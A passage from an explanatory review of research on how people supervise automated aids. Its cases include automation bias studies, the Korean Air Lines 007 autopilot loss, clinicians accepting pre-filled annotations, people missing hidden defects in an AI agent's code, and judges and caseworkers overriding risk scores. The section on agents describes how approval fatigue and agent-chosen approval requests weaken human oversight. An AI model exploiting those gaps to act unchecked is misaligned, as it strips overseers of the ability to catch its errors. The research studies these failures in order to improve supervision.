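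In another of Skitka's experiments, students who worked in pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students who worked alone. The experiment had 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring.

### Failing to look, or looking without seeing

A commission error can happen because the supervisor doesn't check the other information, or because they check it but give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by removing the need to look for that information. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner after a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The researchers told the students how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and varied these figures over 18 choices.

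On average, students followed the computer about as often as the gauges, which suggests they had no general preference for computers. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked and discounted them.

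This evidence is indirect because different people made the choices, on paper and with nothing else to do. It shows that people can weigh a computer against a gauge sensibly when shown both. But a student busy with a joystick might read a gauge, notice the conflict and follow the aid anyway to save time.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of attention. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor an automatic process, and automation bias in people who receive advice. In both cases, a person who trusts the machine moves their attention elsewhere. An operator who stops watching a process makes much the same mistake as a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without opening the test results. How far attention drifts depends on the person, the situation and the system. Their account covers most kinds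 of automation bias, but it allows that some people attend to contradictory information and then discount it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how this could develop. Each time the aid is right, the supervisor trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. As long as the aid stays right, checking less does no harm, which encourages the supervisor to check even less. A failure makes the supervisor trust the aid less and check it more, and it has a larger effect than a success.

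They also designed an experiment that comes closer than most to identifying why people miss an override. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and repaired it if the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could verify each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, which appeared for ten seconds at a time, so the researchers had a record of every reading a student opened. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and how they compared.

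Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

By this evidence, inattention caused nearly all of the misses and open deference caused one. However, the students' expectations may have caused some of the inattention. Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were correct. It was much lower. They may have expected the reading to confirm the diagnosis and so seen what they expected, in which case assumed agreement made them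 inattentive. Or they may have paid no attention to the number and, when asked, worked out what it should have been. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the students what they expected to see before letting them open the reading.

An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 students, suggests that people often look at information that contradicts an aid without taking it in. Eighteen students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, but these 11 spent no longer than usual. An organisation that judged its supervisors by which screens they opened would have counted all 11 as careful.

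Students who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to miss a later failure. In the experiment with 88 students, two of the 44 who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. It made no detectable difference whether the aid had been right five or 20 times just before its final failure. The students' attention therefore did not noticeably fade as successes accumulated, but the experiment could easily have missed a gradual decline because it had only 11 errors to analyse and lasted a few hours rather than months or years.

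The effort of checking also mattered. In the earlier experiment, students checked simple faults almost completely but were less thorough with the most complex ones, which they could verify only by intervening in the system and watching what happened. This difference was most noticeable among students whose aid also carried out repairs, and who were no longer used to operating the controls.

The students had trained for only a few hours on an invented system, but professionals also follow advice that conflicts with what they can observe. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. The pilots did considerably better with an aid when it was right, but worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only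 identified where the ice was.

### Automation surprise and Korean Air Lines flight 007

In these experiments, people could compare a definite recommendation with their instruments. Supervisors may have nothing so obvious to compare when a system keeps doing something other than what they think they asked for. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, uses the established term "automation surprise" for automation behaving in a way its supervisor did not expect. Often the crew believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, which responds differently to the same circumstances.

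On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. In heading mode, the autopilot held the compass direction that the crew had set; in navigation mode, it followed the programmed route. A crew would normally fly a heading after take-off and then select navigation mode to join the route. According to Barshi, the loss probably happened partly because the pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had remained in heading mode.

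The International Civil Aviation Organization reopened its investigation in 1993, after Russia handed over the flight recorders, and concluded that the autopilot could have kept holding its old heading for either of two reasons. The crew might never have selected navigation mode, or they might have selected it when the aircraft was already too far from the route for the navigation system to take over. The aircraft flew an almost constant heading for more than five hours.

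An aircraft flying one degree off course is only about a mile from its route after 60 miles, and nothing about the flight feels unusual. The error grows with distance, but a crew that believes it is on the programmed route has no reason to check for one. Flight 007's crew kept reporting their position as if they were following the route.

This is the clearest case here of assumed agreement. The pilots had a definite plan and behaved as though the autopilot were following it. They were probably not deferring to the autopilot, because nothing suggests that they knew it was holding a different course and trusted it over their own plan. They were also inattentive and missed signs of the wrong mode for hours, but expecting the autopilot to follow their plan helps explain why. Still, investigators could only infer the pilots' beliefs from their actions, and tired pilots with no particular belief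 about the mode might have behaved the same way.

If the crew did select navigation mode too late, their instruction had no effect, which resembles a failed override. Barshi cites Dekker and Woods's description of automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong". When a system has the authority to act on its own and does not clearly signal that it has failed to do what its supervisor intended, the supervisor's expectation does not change.

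### Clinicians and annotations that were already filled in

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tried to find out when people expect an aid to have the right answer. They asked 14 medical students and four medical school graduates to annotate patients' notes by finding each medical term and matching it to the right concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Matching can be difficult because a term like "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

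In the first stage, some participants saw ten suggested concepts whenever they highlighted a term, and could either choose one or search for a better match. They were good at judging when to search. They searched 17% of the time when the list contained the right concept, and more than 80% of the time when the tool had failed to find it.

For one group of seven, the researchers also deleted the right concept from some lists where the tool had found it. Participants might reasonably have expected the tool to succeed on these terms. They searched in 73% of these cases, compared with 82% when the tool had failed by itself. On average they found and correctly labelled 53% of these terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some decided that no matching concept existed, while others chose a similar one, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right concept was "echocardiogram".

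Levy and colleagues conclude that participants searched less because they believed the tool would have found the right concept if there had been one. This is close to assumed agreement, since participants expected the list to contain what they would have chosen. But the researchers inferred this expectation from the searches. The lists from which the researchers had deleted only the best answer may also have contained better alternatives than the lists where the tool had failed completely, so more participants may have settled for one of those alternatives.

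In the second stage, the software had already highlighted and labelled many of the terms for most participants. They could accept each annotation with a click, change it or delete it. The typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Some of these errors were easy to spot. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten participants accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defined as mental perseverance. One group also saw highlights on text that should not have been annotated, and on average left a third of them in place.

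More worryingly, the typical participant with suggestions annotated 58% of the terms that the software had not highlighted, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three people had no suggestions, so this comparison is weak by itself, but Levy and colleagues also compared participants with their own earlier work. Those who now had suggestions annotated an average of 12% fewer such terms than in the first stage, while those without annotated 4% more. Participants with suggestions still found slightly more terms overall because the suggestions covered so many of the easier ones.

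Participants did not notice that they were adding less. All of those asked said that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to annotate. One, whose share of these terms had dropped from 63% to 37%, said they had double-checked for anything the software had left out. Another had reviewed the text just in case, but remarked that "the marked sections were fairly comprehensive". That remark hints at assumed agreement, the belief that the software had already marked most of what a person would mark. Inattention would also explain the omissions, since highlighted words draw the eye away from the rest of the page. Deference seems less likely, because participants readily corrected most of the wrong labels.

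Skill at the task did not clearly protect participants from accepting wrong labels. One participant with above-average accuracy in the first stage accepted 58% of them, while the participant who accepted the fewest had been below average. Levy and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which a decision aid helped the weaker readers but made the best ones worse. The best readers make more correct judgements on their own, so more of their judgements can be changed from right to wrong. On this evidence, a hospital could not assume that its most capable staff would catch the aid's errors.

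Nobody's treatment depended on these annotations, and people may take more care with a real patient. But the task resembles other work in which a machine produces a first draft and a person completes it. The person can easily see what the machine included, but has to read the original to find what it left out.

### Checking an AI agent's work without finding the defect

People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem, because an agent can return a large piece of finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people who knew at least basic Python checked an agent's code. Each person completed six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in another two, and had a defect that the check missed in the last two. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered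 only basic functions.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and a refund of the same amount, which should leave a balance of zero.

Of the 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, 28 ended with the defect fixed and 43 did not.

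| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect in 35 of 71 attempts, although the paper's conclusion says they "never produced" it. When they didn't produce it, they usually missed the defect. Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the minimum, so the amount of activity was a poor guide to whether they would catch the defect.

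Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed. In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed. They were about as likely as before to make extra checks, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing better checks and understanding the results.

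The table shows that the misses had more than one cause. In five attempts, participants produced the evidence but did not recognise it, like the students who opened a reading without taking it in. In four others, they recognised the defect but did not fix it. Participants who tested the wrong risk were attentive and sceptical enough to test the agent's work, but did not think of the right test. Lack of skill is a likely cause of those misses and may have contributed to many of the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

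In the other 29 attempts, participants made only general checks or none beyond the minimum. One participant said of the tests and the automatic check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This could be assumed agreement, if the participant supposed that the agent had understood the requirements as they did. It could also be deference to the tests or a decision not to spend more time on a task that did not matter. Another participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have put more effort into a serious one.

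The confidence ratings cannot distinguish these possibilities, because participants gave them after finishing and might have been equally confident in each case. A better test would ask participants, before anyone runs the code, what the balance should be after a charge and an equal refund, and what the agent's code will produce. Participants who answer zero to both without checking have assumed agreement. Those who give their own answer but would accept whatever the code produces are deferring to it. Inattention is harder to test this way, because the question would remind participants about refunds.

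Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one in which the automatic check had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If this result holds up, one success may be enough to make people expect the agent's work to be fine again. But those 11 attempts came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others.

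In interviews with 12 other regular AI users, the researchers found that people sometimes stop checking on purpose. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another knew about the habit and described it as a problem of discipline. Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Checking less can be a sensible choice for unimportant work, but these accounts suggest that people do not always realise they have made it.

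### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

The coding experiment lasted only one session, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, because relying on AI erodes the abilities that supervision requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice but must still take over in the situations the machine cannot handle.

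Agents make it easier to miss a needed override, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, explanations, tool requests and results faster than anyone can read them. It also decides when to request approval, so users respond to the steps it presents and may never see the ones that matter. After many such requests, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

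Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is closer to assumed agreement than approval fatigue is. A user who reads a plan, agrees with it and approves it has checked what the agent intends to do. If the user then skips reviewing the actions because the plan was good, they haven't checked that the actions match the plan. A user with approval fatigue has stopped paying attention and may have no view of the plan at all.

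The errors may also spread beyond the person who missed them, because developers often train AI on records of what people accepted or corrected. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor supervision reinforces itself through this training. Levy and colleagues describe the same danger with medical annotations. If clinicians leave out the terms that the software missed, a model trained on their work will learn to leave them out too.

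*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It cites strong evidence that people fail to check automated work closely, but weaker evidence of a lasting loss of ability. Some of it comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and some from developers' accounts of their own experience.

Other evidence complicates the argument. In the coding experiment, people who said they often used agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Neither finding rules out a decline, because frequent users may have started with more skill, and users can interrupt an agent without having noticed an important error. To measure a decline directly, researchers would have to follow the same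 supervisors for months and test them on errors planted in their ordinary work, with and without the agent.

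## When supervisors do override, are they right?

A supervisor who notices that an aid has decided differently still has to work out which of them is right. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) shows that people who use a good aid selectively can end up worse off than people who have no aid.

In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them. Considering the advice uses up time, so when the person rejects it and solves the problem alone, the answer is right only 40% of the time. If the person cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, 70% of the accepted half are right, and the overall accuracy is

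0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The person would have done better by ignoring the aid (60%) or by accepting everything (70%).

To gain from being selective, the person has to choose the right half of the recommendations to accept. If a share p of the accepted recommendations is right, overall accuracy is 0.5p + 0.2. This reaches 60%, the same as working alone, when p is 80%. It reaches 70%, the same as accepting everything, only when p is 100%, meaning every accepted recommendation is right.

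Lehner and colleagues also calculate the results for people who have some ability to tell when to use the aid.

| How the person uses the aid | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts half of the recommendations, whether right or wrong | 55% |
| Ignores it | 60% |
| Accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones | 66% |
| Accepts everything | 70% |
| Works alone when expecting to succeed, and otherwise accepts the aid's answer | 74% |

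The last strategy is the only one here that beats the aid. It assumes that people can correctly predict 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem alone, and that choosing takes no time. They need to know their own limits rather than the aid's, which may be difficult, since the air traffic controllers in the Swedish experiment could not describe their own habits accurately.

Shared errors reduce the value of an override. Suppose lack of time does not reduce the accuracy of the person in the third row, who is still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice. Overall accuracy would then be 74%. But if the person can solve only problems that the aid also solves, rejecting a wrong answer always leads to another wrong answer, and overall accuracy falls to 67%. Lehner and colleagues call the effect of shared errors small, but the cases they compared were not equivalent.

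Many supervised decisions have only two options, such as whether to investigate a report. Overriding the aid then means choosing the other option, so an override is right exactly when the aid was wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding improves results only if the aid was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A supervisor who randomly overrode an aid that is 70% accurate would be right in only 30% of those cases.

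Lehner and colleagues argue that, without evidence to the contrary, one should assume people cannot tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice. If they could, a less accurate person would be correcting a more accurate aid. But that person may still know something the aid does not.

### Wrong scores on a child maltreatment hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals override an aid when it is wrong. From August 2016, screeners on the county's child maltreatment hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether a report needed an investigation. An algorithm calculated the score from county records, including the family's earlier contact with child welfare, the courts and health services. It predicted whether the county would remove a child from home and whether somebody would report the child again. The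 screen displayed the highest score for any child in the family. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and screeners needed a superior's approval to close the report without one.

For some families, the software wrongly read items in the records as zero, so screeners saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores that the screeners should have seen. The error had created a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers create the groups to compare. Showing screeners false scores on purpose would have been unethical. The researchers excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals to analyse.

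If screeners had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated the same share of cases at each score, whether the score was correct or not.

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, but too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

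Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels, even though each override needed approval. They were even better at handling scores that were too low. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were less consistent when scores were too high, and clearly investigated fewer of these cases only in the highest range.

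Many of these overrides seem to have been right. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 that was too low, more than half of the investigations led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of other investigations with the same displayed scores.

After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable cases before, so they had not simply ignored it.

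However, these results do not show that anyone noticed the errors. Screeners could still read the original records, which the fault did not affect, and they had heard the caller's account. A screener who judged each case on this information would have gone against wrong scores more often than correct ones, without suspecting that any were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had also shown the figures behind the score, but they add that staff might instead have trusted those figures and stopped opening the original records.

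The recalculated scores were not always a good guide to danger either. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department, later versions of the tool were no longer designed to predict new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Some screeners who rejected a correctly calculated score may therefore have been right about the child.

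The screeners had also learned to make these decisions from the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline staff made decisions closer to the scores than did senior staff who had worked without the tool. Newer staff may have followed the scores because they were less confident in their own reading of a case. If so, an agency with high turnover could gradually lose the people best able to correct the tool's mistakes.

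Interviews at the same hotline support the idea that staff used information the tool lacked. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four of their superiors. How far staff relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about a family's circumstances, but also on pressure from the organisation about how to use the tool. A screener only recommends a decision and a superior makes it, so each correction that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured may be the work of two people.

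### How caseworkers explained away disagreement

The hotline data show what staff decided but not how they reasoned. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal from home within two years. They were told to discuss each report before looking at the score.

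When the score matched their view, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. One said that a low score "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no one questioning a score that agreed with the team. Similarly, Dutch police officers placed more trust in advice that matched their own view.

Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a score of 8 or 12 did not seem to favour either choice. One caseworker called such scores "useless". The screen showed how often children with each score were later removed, so the teams could have agreed on a level of risk that called for an investigation, but they never discussed these percentages.

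When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for reasons the tool might be wrong. They said that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team decided against an investigation despite a score of 19, because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a caseworker who saw a score of 16 urged colleagues to take seriously some cuts that might have come from abuse or scratching. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation.

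Some of the reasons for rejecting scores were good. The tool did not use information from the new report, so its scores could not reflect a fresh injury or a recent divorce. Other reasons were guesses about how the tool worked. One caseworker attributed a low score to a family history that contained only a drink-driving charge, although this tool did not use parents' criminal records. More worryingly, caseworkers looked for flaws in the tool only when it disagreed with them. A tool that gives too much weight to the past will also do so when it agrees with them.

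The teams sometimes made a game of guessing the score. They expected high scores for families with long histories, so they were predicting the tool's score and not just assuming that it shared their view. But a wrong guess did not necessarily make them reconsider. One caseworker who had guessed 8 learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad", and decided to "stick with 8".

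The transcripts do not include what later happened to the children, so they cannot show how many of these rejections were right. The recordings also date from soon after the county introduced the tool, when caseworkers knew little about it.

### Better decisions without following the score

A score can improve decisions even if people do not follow it more closely. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children. Teams of social workers could see the score for some families and not for others. When they could see it, they investigated about the same share of children overall, and no larger a share of those with high scores. Even so, hospital admissions for injuries were later 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score.

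The teams seem to have become better at choosing which high scores to overrule. Grimon and Mills measured later harm with an index of hospital visits that often result from maltreatment. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had not seen the score, and 0.1 above average when they had. The difference was large but uncertain because few children had that score, and it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

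The teams' notes suggest how the score might have helped. When teams had access to it, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words that separated new events from old ones. The algorithm had already summarised the family's history, so the teams may have had more attention left for what had changed. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

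Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with access to it did slightly better than this rule would have, though the difference was not statistically significant. The social workers in this trial therefore probably lost nothing by overruling the score, unlike the person in Lehner and colleagues' example. They had information about the current report, which the agency had deliberately kept out of the algorithm, and they knew this information was missing.

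### When only one outcome is visible

Grimon and Mills could measure harm among all the children because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigates the family. In many settings, researchers can see only the outcome of the option the supervisor chose.

Suppose an aid recommends releasing 100 defendants before their trials. A judge releases 88 of them and overrides the aid by keeping the other 12 in jail. Of the 88 released, 12 miss a court date or commit a new offence. Nobody can observe whether the 12 jailed defendants would have done the same if released. The court's records would look the same whether all of them would have, making every override right, or none would have, making every override mistaken.

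Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment, explains that a judge may have jailed defendants because of something the risk score did not include. Researchers who assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would therefore miss the knowledge that might justify an override.

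Differences between judges can provide a better answer if courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases all of a similar group of 100 defendants, and 14 misbehave. The first judge's group probably also contained about 14 such people. Twelve of them were among those released, so about two were among the 12 in jail. The first judge's overrides were therefore right in about 17% of cases, hardly better than the 14% expected from jailing 12 people at random.

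### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this approach to study 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

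Few judges released everyone, so Angelova and colleagues estimated how all the defendants would have behaved if released by extending the trend across more and less lenient judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people did not count as less accurate for that reason. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

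About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm by this measure, and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. These figures reflect judges' overall results rather than individual overrides, so even the weaker judges may have made many good overrides that their bad ones outweighed.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. But the 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% estimate, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with six.

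These results depend heavily on the near-random assignment of cases. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Changing how the trend was extended, or counting only some kinds of misconduct, gave similar results. A judge who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the data did about 0.7 points worse in the second half, on average, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

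### Private information, habit and prejudice

Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges differed from the weaker ones mainly in how they used private information, which the judges had but the algorithm did not. The judges read a report on each defendant that included details the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any threat to a victim. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, and years of experience made no clear difference.

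To test whether this information helped, the researchers trained new algorithms to imitate the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. These imitations left out whatever a judge added from other sources, whether insight, prejudice or mood. The better judges were more accurate than their imitations, so what they added was useful. The weaker judges were less accurate than theirs, and would have done better by consistently applying their own usual rules to the recorded facts.

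The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct very well. They also reacted strongly to recent events, jailing more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. This did not detectably reduce misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

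The better judges also tended to be fairer, with smaller differences between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The weaker judges were therefore not trading accuracy for racial fairness. This evidence about what separates good overriders from bad ones is only suggestive, because it comes from just 62 judges. But it fits the child welfare trial, in which social workers benefited from considering facts the algorithm lacked.

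Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe similar evidence of noise from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. An algorithm trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did.

Supervisors outside government also make poor overrides. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. If managers had mostly been overriding because of good private information, those who did so more often should not have done worse. However, frequent overriders may have differed in other ways, such as the applicants available to them. The bail judges' override rates did not predict their performance, so an organisation cannot assume that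 the supervisor who overrides most is the weakest.

Research is mixed on whether doctors are right to depart from medical guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of treatment for an irregular heartbeat in which most departures had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. A doctor deciding whether to depart from a written guideline faces much the same question as a supervisor deciding whether to override an automated aid, which is whether the case is really an exception.

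### Overrides that serve another aim

An override can be wrong by the aid's standard but right by the supervisor's. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to evaluate them on that alone. Sentencing judges, however, may also consider how much punishment an offender deserves.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies the introduction of risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also systematically departed from the recommendations. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The paper's 2019 version reports that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending.

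If the only aim was to prevent new crimes, these overrides were often mistaken. But a judge may believe that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same offence, and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure what a defendant deserves. A judge who is lenient to a young defendant may therefore agree that the risk is high, so it is hard to infer the judge's prediction from the sentence.

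Other overrides are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the same research that black defendants tended to receive longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may reflect bias. An organisation that reviews overrides therefore has to ask why supervisors made each one, as well as whether the aid's prediction came true.

Some judges may also follow or override a recommendation to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, judges may expect less criticism for releasing someone who then commits a crime if they followed a recommendation than if they overrode one.

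Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behavior. They probably overrode the algorithm less often because they could lose their jobs over a visible mistake, not because they had become more convinced by it. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so overriding less did not make their decisions more accurate.

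### Do judges rely on risk scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges often override recommendations, and the scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

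The review also describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. When the judge could see the score, decisions matched its recommendations 70% of the time, but the rates of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The trial involved a single judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, as Raji and Liu point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore a score that is missing from half the cases, so the trial could understate the effect of using it in every case.

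Ignoring that score may have been reasonable. According to the review, a later analysis of the Wisconsin trial found that the score's recommendations were wrong more often than decisions made without it, and that it recommended cash bail too readily. The algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than most of the judges there, so a habit of overriding that could help in Wisconsin could do harm in that court.

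Frequent overriding is also weak evidence that judges examine the recommendations they accept. In Angelova and colleagues' data, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention, so judges took the recommendation into account. They released 88% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, but court records cannot show how carefully they read those cases first.

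## Why do some overrides fail to take effect?

When a system acts on its own, an override can fail because the system never receives the supervisor's instruction, or because it acts against the instruction a few seconds later. Supervisors who assume that the system will follow their last instruction have no reason to check, and may lose the time they need to try something else. A judge who overrules a risk score does not face this problem, because the court carries out the judge's decision and the score cannot reverse it.

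An override can fail in at least four ways, as the manager with the junk-mail filter might discover.

| Why the override fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The command never reaches the system | The manager marks a supplier as safe on a phone that has lost its connection |
| The system resumes its earlier goal | The manager moves an invoice back to the inbox, and the filter's next scan returns it to junk |
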